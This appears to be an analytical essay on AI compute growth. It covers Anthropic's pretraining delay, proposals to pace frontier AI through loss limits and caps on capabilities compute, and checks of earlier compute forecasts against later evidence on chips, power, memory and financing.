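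The six weeks may free a fair number of chips, but only briefly. Nesov's outside guess for the next run was 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A three-month run of that size, at 40% of peak 8-bit speed, would occupy about 240,000 H100-equivalents, or twice as many with 16-bit numbers. Forecasts of Anthropic's electrical capacity suggest it will have roughly 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, so the run would need about 5% to 10% of those chips.

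Anthropic could use those chips for customers, experiments or more reinforcement learning. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't tell which reader is right without knowing how Anthropic uses its compute.

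Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. The delay therefore weakened rivalry more clearly than OpenAI's pauses did, since Anthropic accepted a competitive disadvantage without an incident forcing it to. The delay did not weaken the case for larger training runs, because Anthropic still plans to train the model.

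### The accord, the hotline and the proposed limits

President Trump gathered the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). Amodei signed but called it only "a start".

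The accord could require companies to do more safety work before a release, but it gives them no reason to order fewer chips. Trump backed more data centres at the same time, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

Trump had met Xi Jinping the week before, and the two agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. The White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents. Better information might make each side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, but neither side can use a hotline to verify that the other has slowed down. Trump soon ruled out a slowdown in the United States, telling reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot". The agreement may have made racing slightly less risky, but Trump gave no sign that it had reduced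 his desire to win.

According to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI warned in September that laboratories might have to slow down as AI automated more research and monitoring became less reliable. In November he proposed "common limits" for deciding when to do so. As Kaplan describes them, each company would promise not to go past a certain level of loss, or of other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

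A limit on loss restricts the result of pretraining but not the number of chips used, so it is harder to avoid through efficiency. If a company halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, it can build a stronger model under a cap on training FLOP, but a cap on loss still stops it at the same point. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase preferred limiting loss rather than compute for this reason.

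The weakness of limiting loss is that a company at the limit could put all its spare compute into reinforcement learning and longer answers, which improved o1 and o3 at almost constant loss. Different tokenizers and datasets also make it hard to set a common limit. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but named three drawbacks of basing limits on loss, and wants any complete scheme to make up for them. No company has committed to a specific number so far, but if companies did adopt such limits, scaling laws would give them less reason to run ever-larger pretraining, at least until their monitoring caught up.

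The ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The full ban would remove the prize that AGI rivals are competing for. Because it has not passed, it can so far have affected only what companies and investors expect.

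### Where the chips would go

Slowing AI development need not reduce total compute, because companies can move chips from research to other work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on 17 November, suggests capping the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026), published the same day, tries to define which work should count as improving capabilities.

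Capabilities activities include experimenting on algorithms and data, creating training data, training more capable models, and using AI internally to support any of these. Serving customers doesn't count unless the company trains on the results. Some narrow safety research and product development is also exempt. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work, because Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless work than let companies relabel research to escape the cap.

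Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a simpler rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer exemptions so that companies can keep using compute for safety and people outside the companies keep access to the models. Their example shows the intended shift as percentages of one company's compute.

| Use | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 66 | 20 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
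| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Safety and other research | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The company owns the same number of chips in both columns. If its fleet tripled over the next year, as the world's stock did in 2025, a 20% share would give it 60 units of capabilities compute, nearly the 66 it had before the cap, and its compute for serving would grow eightfold.

A cap on the share can even give a company a reason to buy more chips. Larsen and Dean also consider a 15% cap, under which every chip used for capabilities requires a fleet of 6.7 chips. To get back to 66 units, the company would need

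66 / 0.15 = 440 units

of total compute, or 4.4 times what it started with. The five largest frontier developers increased their combined compute 4.2-fold in 2025, so at that pace it would take about a year. Regulators could avoid this by capping the amount of capabilities compute instead of its share. Without such a change, a company that wants to win the race has to find enough customers or safety projects to keep the other 85% of its chips occupied.

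The developer might struggle to profit from the extra serving capacity, which rises 2.7-fold in the example. If every developer did the same and prices fell until customers used all the capacity, the effect on prices and revenue would depend on the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1.11, as Demirer and colleagues estimate, prices would fall by a factor of 2.4 and revenue would rise by 10%. With an elasticity of 0.7, as Zhang and colleagues found, prices would fall by a factor of 4.1 and revenue would fall by a third. Demand exceeded supply in 2026, so customers would probably have taken much of the extra capacity before prices fell that far.

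Pacing could also make each model more profitable. If all developers slowed down together, each would have longer to earn back a model's cost before customers left for a better one. A developer that slowed down alone would lose customers sooner, so one considering a slowdown has a commercial reason to want rules that cover its competitors.

To verify compliance with a cap, Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job, publish the totals about every two weeks, and have a third party audit them. The audit would include a random sample of projects the company classed as non-capabilities work. They admit that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company under a 15% cap might really be using 21%.

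Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even rules that never mention compute depend on disclosures of how companies allocate it. A company could obey a waiting period on its monitored chips and break it on others. Anthropic has published some figures on its compute allocation and expects them to change if companies coordinate on pacing. This is evidence that Anthropic is willing to report, though it has not accepted a cap.

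### The race inside the case for pacing

Amodei wants AI development to slow down but opposes stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also expects great benefits from AI and believes people can build it safely.

Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block dangerous models, including ones that a company uses only internally. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. Amodei would restrict chips only when they might go to China, and he supports export controls and three bills to that end. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies the bills as MATCH, AI Overwatch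 and Chip Security.

The restriction on China is part of the argument for slowing down at home. If the United States can slow down only as far as its lead allows, a larger lead gives it more time for safety. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Someone who accepts his reasoning should want that lead to grow, either by limiting China's compute or by adding American compute. Aschenbrenner used the same idea in 2024 to argue for building quickly.

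Competition between companies persists in the same way. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's safety practices attract staff and customers and rivals copy those practices. He accepts that this works best for the leading company and that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to win the race on safety, and thinks its standards are still too low to justify that.

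In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley put the argument in numbers. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it builds it quickly itself, but only 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. If every company believes it is more careful than the others, they will all continue, and each will need enough chips to stay ahead.

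The AI Futures Project rejects the order of Amodei's steps. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Lifland says Amodei seems to think the right domestic choices could be enough.

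The group's models also suggest that Anthropic's voluntary steps would gain little time. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and the milestones differ.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before research use | 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
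| 15% cap on capabilities compute | 1 year | Intelligence explosion |

The estimate for the pretraining delay is low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The estimates for waiting periods assume that a company applies them to every new model from now on. Anthropic has called the practice an experiment and has not promised to apply it to every model. If the estimates are roughly right, limiting research compute slows AI far more than delaying one training run.

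If negotiations fail and China seems determined to reach superintelligence regardless, Lifland's fallback is for the United States to resume the race "as slowly as possible without losing". The country would then need enough compute in reserve to move quickly, so it might keep building data centres even during a successful pause. He and his colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That answers part of Amodei's worry, but it wouldn't slow Chinese research that doesn't depend on American work.

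### The fall in AI shares

On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Chip shares fell further, with the PHLX semiconductor index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, slightly below its level a month earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (December 2026).

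Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors doubted companies could finance their plans, doubted the returns on AI spending, and feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. The last fear had some basis, since the incoming governor of Texas wanted to pause data-centre permits.

Orders seem to have held up after share prices fell. The market researcher IDC found that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders were taking about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). Those commitments may predate the fall in shares, so they are better evidence that buyers had not cancelled orders than that buyers would keep placing them. Chip purchases had also kept growing after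 Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025.

Lower share prices matter more than they did then, because the large cloud companies now spend more than their operations bring in, and OpenAI depends on new investors. In late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Basu reported. That amount would cover about seven months of its compute spending. To raise $30 billion, OpenAI would have to sell about 2.1% of the company, or about 2.9% if its valuation fell by a quarter, as the chip index did. Altman had also postponed a public sale of shares until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", so the company can't raise money that way for now.

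Debt is similar. One extra percentage point of interest on a $24 billion loan, the size of the largest one financing Anthropic's chips, would cost $240 million a year. Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, so it could easily absorb that increase, but it would struggle much more if lenders refused new loans altogether.

Of the three worries, only the one about returns affects an incentive to buy compute. It weakens the case for buying chips to serve customers, especially if competition keeps lowering prices. Financing trouble would limit what companies can buy even if they want chips as much as before. A 12% fall in a share index is also far from the financial collapse that a business-as-usual forecast rules out. Projects already under way would keep the installed stock growing through 2027 even if new orders had stopped in November. The budgets cloud companies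 announce with their results in early 2027 will be the first good evidence of whether the fall changed their plans.

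## Compute forecasts and how they have fared

Most compute forecasts estimate how many chips and how much electricity suppliers can provide, then assume someone will pay for them. Three well-known forecasts are now old enough to check. In 2024 Epoch AI studied how large a training run could be by 2030. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast the world's stock of AI chips for its scenario "AI 2027", and Kumar and Manning forecast how many very large models developers would release.

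### How large a training run could be by 2030

Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. The paper looked for anything that would stop this growth by 2030, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 10,000 times the estimated compute of GPT-4.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows, in FLOP |
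|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many American sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The latency limit exists because a model learns from one batch of data after another, and each batch takes some minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. Larger batches help only up to a point, so adding chips eventually stops speeding up the run.

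Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit. Its estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

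The study projected that American AI data centres would have about 30 gigawatts of power in 2030, of which one company might use 8 for a single training run. The 30-gigawatt projection now looks too low. Europe 2031, a scenario project with its own compute forecast, estimates that the world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If the American share was 72%, as it is for chips, the United States already had about 22 gigawatts.

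Training runs have grown less regularly. Fourfold annual growth from Llama's release in July 2024 implies a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and Grok 4 used three times that. No larger run has become public since. By December 2026 the same trend implied about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Grok 4's total. Nesov's outside guess for Anthropic's delayed run, 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would be close to the trend. If the largest run was still the size of Grok 4 in December 2026, it would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

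The chips for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably exist. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 100 million H100-equivalents could support a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the smaller run would need about 22 million, or 13 times OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. The study explicitly left out whether anyone would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a run.

### The AI 2027 forecast

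Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to "AI 2027", predicted that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The growth rate is the product of two others:

1.35 (better chips) × 1.65 (more chips) ≈ 2.25 a year

The second factor comes from the supply chain. Dean expected output of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors, to double each year. Dean then divided by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make, which gives about 1.65.

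From the end of March to the end of 2025 is three-quarters of a year, so the forecast for that date is

10 million × 2.25^0.75 = 18.4 million

Dean's table lists 18 million. Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, 9% more than the formula gives, and that 12 to 16 million were operating. The formula's figure is 15% to 53% higher than the number operating, but sales are the fairer comparison because Dean built the forecast from chip production.

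The forecast was accurate partly by luck, because Dean's starting point was too high and the growth rate too low, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. Dean put the stock at 8.5 million at the end of 2024, so the forecast implies growth of 2.1 times in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the stock roughly tripled that year, which means it started at about 6.7 million.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later evidence |
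|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million operating |
| Leading developer's fleet around then | 1.6 million | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Its spending on compute in 2025 | $12.5 to $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Its spending on compute in 2026 | $30 to $40 billion | $50 billion planned |
| Power per H100-equivalent in 2025 | 750 watts | About 1,090 watts at OpenAI |
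| Largest run finished by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known) |

The forecast was much more accurate about how many chips OpenAI would have than about how developers would use them. The largest training run in the forecast was eight times the size of Grok 4's. Secrecy may explain part of that gap, but Dean also assumed that OpenAI used 73% of its 2024 compute for training runs and customers, and only 4% for research experiments. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took most of it. The two analyses may classify some work differently, but a company that uses so much of its compute for experiments has less left for a single large run.

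The stock is on course to reach 100 million early. If about 13 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025, sales only have to double in each of the next two years:

20 + 27 + 53 = 100 million

Sales have recently grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million in the third quarter of 2027 and reach about 137 million by December, before subtracting retired chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Dean's estimate for world production in all of 2023 was also 2 million.

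### Kumar and Manning's count of large models

Kumar and Manning wanted to know how many models would fall under laws that apply above a fixed amount of training compute. They needed a growth rate for total AI compute and had two candidates. Compute used to train notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. Dean's forecast seemed to give 3.4. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight because the analysis behind it was more detailed:

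0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 = 4.1

The 3.4 is a misreading, however. In Dean's forecast it is the growth of the leading company's compute, which combines the world's 2.25 with a 1.5-fold annual increase in that company's share. Kumar and Manning took the 1.5 to be a rise in the share of the world's AI chips that do AI work. With the world rate, the same weighting gives

0.75 × 2.25 + 0.25 × 6.3 = 3.3

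That is closer to the growth Epoch AI has since measured, about threefold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026. Kumar and Manning called their weighting subjective and also published results for other weightings. The table gives their median estimates of how many models will have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of each year.

| Weight on 6.3 | Growth per year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
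|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7× | 5 | 18 | 36 | 64 |
| 25% (their choice) | 4.1× | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| 33% | 4.4× | 8 | 26 | 53 | 87 |
| 50% | 4.9× | 9 | 31 | 59 | 101 |

A growth rate of 3.3 lies below the whole table, so the corrected median for 2028 should be under 64.

To get from total compute to a number of models, Kumar and Manning took the 40% that they assigned to training released models and divided it by size. In past years, models less than a tenth as large as the year's biggest had used only about a tenth of all training compute. If that proportion holds at every size, the number of new models above a threshold T in one year is roughly

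N = (1/s) × ln(M/T)

where M is the compute of the largest run and s is its share of the year's training compute. Kumar and Manning let s vary from 5% to 50%, with a middle value of about 16%. Their growth rate then makes the largest run of 2026 about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and

N = (1/0.16) × ln(15) ≈ 17

which matches the rise in their median from 7 to 24.

Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP lowers counts of models above that threshold. Nesov's revised assumptions about the Opus 4 models, for example, cut their estimated compute by a factor of four, to about 0.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which moves them below the threshold. If every developer's runs were a quarter as large as Kumar and Manning assumed, the formula would give 8 new models for 2026 instead of 17. Because the runs' compute grows about fourfold a year, the world would reach 24 models a year later, at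 the end of 2027. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the other developers' runs may be more than a quarter as large as assumed.

The 40% share also looks doubtful. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs 1% or 2% of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter, so 40% would pay for 20 to 40 such runs. Unless its few largest models used most of that 40%, much less than 40% went to training the models it released.

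Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has the same weakness. It projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Epoch AI counts a base model and its later versions as one, so the gap between the two forecasts is larger than the difference between 24 and 30. Only two models were known to be above the threshold in April 2025.

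### Power, packaging and memory

AI now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dean expected 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while Europe 2031 puts the figure at 30 for the same time. The two figures may count cooling and other equipment differently, but OpenAI's disclosed capacity also implies more power per chip than Dean assumed. Power could therefore limit growth sooner than a forecast based on chip production suggests.

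Companies have so far found the power for ever-larger sites. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 now holds the record, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Two more doublings would take it to 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to be more than twice as large as Colossus 2, but it should have only 3.7 million by then. Growth at single sites may therefore be about to slow, though developers can still spread a training run across several sites.

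Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investor memo and so a weak source, puts the wait for electrical transformers at more than 160 weeks. That is a year longer than a gigawatt-scale data centre takes to build, so a company that has not already ordered transformers could finish the building and be unable to connect it to power.

Packaging was the tightest part of the chip supply chain in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The four largest American designers of AI chips were buying nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Capacity grew by a factor of almost 1.9, close to the doubling Dean expected, and the shortage eased.

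Memory then became the bottleneck. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory have sold nearly everything they can produce, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Each new chip also needs more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent a total of $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

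Designers of AI chips cannot get much more high-bandwidth memory or packaging by outbidding other industries, because they already used over 90% of both in 2025. They used only about 12% of advanced processor wafers, so they could still take capacity from makers of phones and computers. That option will shrink as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process. Dean expected processor wafers to become the main limit after 2027 and to slow growth in chip production from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25.

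Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, and even for its lithography machines. If such offers succeed, forecasts that treat factory plans as fixed will underestimate growth.

### The longest useful training run

A developer can get more compute from the same chips by training for longer. Since 2020, training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. But to finish a longer run by the same date, the developer has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run lasting d years achieves

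effective compute ∝ d × e^(−gd)

which is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and 1/g = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

On the current trend, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as the Rosetta Stone analysis estimated, the best length falls to 5.7 months. Developers have less reason to stop early if they can add new chips during a run, which Epoch AI thinks is possible with some engineering.

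Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth in training compute falls to 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster. The limit on run length also affects Epoch AI's figures for 2030, because a 5-gigawatt campus could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP only by training for more than 300 days, over a month longer than the best length. A developer would do better to use more power for less time.

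### Paying for growth

The cash that the five largest American cloud companies get from their operations has grown only 23% a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 70% for their capital expenditure. If the two were equal in the third quarter of 2026, as Epoch AI projected, a year of the same growth would leave operations covering

1.23 / 1.70 = 72%

of capital expenditure, and two years would leave them covering 52%.

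Alphabet has already sold $85 billion of shares to help fill the gap, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash*. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026 from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operations brought in 30% more cash. All five companies were still profitable, and all except Oracle had large cash reserves.

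Financial analysts have repeatedly forecast too little spending. In August 2025 Omdia, a market research firm, expected sales of AI chips to reach $207 billion that year and grow to only $286 billion by 2030. Its forecast for 2025 was close. But according to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of $240 billion. Sales have grown since then and have almost certainly already passed Omdia's figure for 2030. Analysts' consensus forecast for 2026 capital expenditure likewise rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

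The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Given how earlier forecasts fared, this plateau may reflect analysts' caution about distant years more than any specific reason for spending to stop growing.

Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Suppose sales follow the current trend through 2027, spending then stays level, and each dollar continues to buy 1.49 times as much computing power each year as the year before. The cumulative total sold would grow about 1.9-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2030.

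### How long leading developers can outgrow the world

In Epoch AI's example of two leading developers that start with a fifth of the world's compute, theirs quadruples each year while the world total triples. Their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t

It reaches 40% when (4/3)^t = 2, so

t = ln 2 / ln(4/3) = 2.4 years

Another doubling takes the same time, so they would hold 80% after 4.8 years. They would have all of it after 5.6 years, but growth would have to slow before then because other users also need chips.

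The example has fitted 2026 fairly well. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had 2.9 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, or 18%. Forecasts of their electrical capacity imply that they will have roughly 10 million between them at the end of 2026. If the operating stock grew 2.6-fold, to 42 million, their share would be 24%, which is a third higher. This is more a consistency check than a measurement, because the 10 million is a forecast.

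If Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI grow as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic, the headroom runs out much sooner. Together the five developers had 38% of the operating stock at the end of 2025, and at the same relative rate they would reach 80% by the middle of 2028. Dean expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined 31% by the end of 2027, a little less than the 36% in Epoch AI's example. Dean forecast 12% for xAI, assuming it would keep all its chips, but it has since rented many of them to Anthropic and Google.

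### Forecasts from 2026 and the slowdown after 2027

Newer forecasts mostly agree that compute will grow quickly through 2027 but disagree about what follows. The AI Futures Project had expected AI data centres to reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031 revised this to about 370 gigawatts by 2031, with annual growth slowing from around 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. These rates are for electrical power, so compute would grow somewhat faster as chips become more efficient.

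The main reason for the slowdown is lithography. Europe 2031 projects that the world will have about 700 of ASML's most advanced machines by 2031. If these machines made only AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could produce enough chips to use 780 to 870 gigawatts. If they spent half their time on other products, the range would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, not far above the forecast. A shortage of memory or packaging would lower that range further.

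The property company JLL expects the capacity of all the world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, to grow from 103 gigawatts to 200 by 2030, according to Tomales Bay Capital. Europe 2031 expects nearly twice that capacity for AI alone. The two forecasts can't both be right, even though their dates differ by a year.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on training compute, predicts that growth will become three to four times slower after 2027 to 2029, so progress that took six years would take 20 to 25. Measured on a logarithmic scale, that slowdown would reduce annual growth from fivefold to between 1.5 and 1.7 times. Better chips alone would provide almost that much, so the forecast is roughly what would happen if spending on the largest runs stopped rising.

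Whether spending stops rising depends on why companies buy compute, which most of these forecasts leave outside the calculation.

| Forecast | What it calculates | What it assumes about buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Power, chips, data and latency | Developers will pay for larger runs |
| Dean, 2025 | Chip supply, and each developer's share and revenue | Customers' demand keeps growing |
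| Kumar and Manning, 2025 | Number of models at each size | Past growth continues |
| Epoch AI's model counts, 2025 | Three paths for investment | Investors respond to AI progress and revenue |
| Europe 2031, 2026 | Chip supply and announced sites | Every chip finds a buyer |

Epoch AI's 2024 study assumes that developers expect larger training runs to produce better models, since they would otherwise have no reason to want a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Dean's forecast does more to justify demand by projecting revenue. It had the leading company reach annualized revenue of $50 billion by the end of 2026, and Anthropic passed $47 billion in May. Rivalry enters Dean's forecast in the last quarter of 2027, when the leading company races to automate research, which changes how it uses its chips but not how many chips the world produces.

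Epoch AI's forecast of model counts comes closest to treating the incentive to invest as a variable. In the median scenario, investment in the largest training cluster triples each year, in line with revenue, and reaches $200 billion by 2030. If AI progress disappoints, investment levels off at $30 billion. If investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy, it reaches $1 trillion. The resulting number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030 ranges from 61 to 528. Much of that range comes from differences in what investors believe, which can't be predicted from estimates of chip or power supply.

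None of the five calculates how much extra compute firms or states would buy because of their rivals. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, does name changes in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most likely reasons for growth to depart from its trend, along with shortages of chips or energy and the automation of research.
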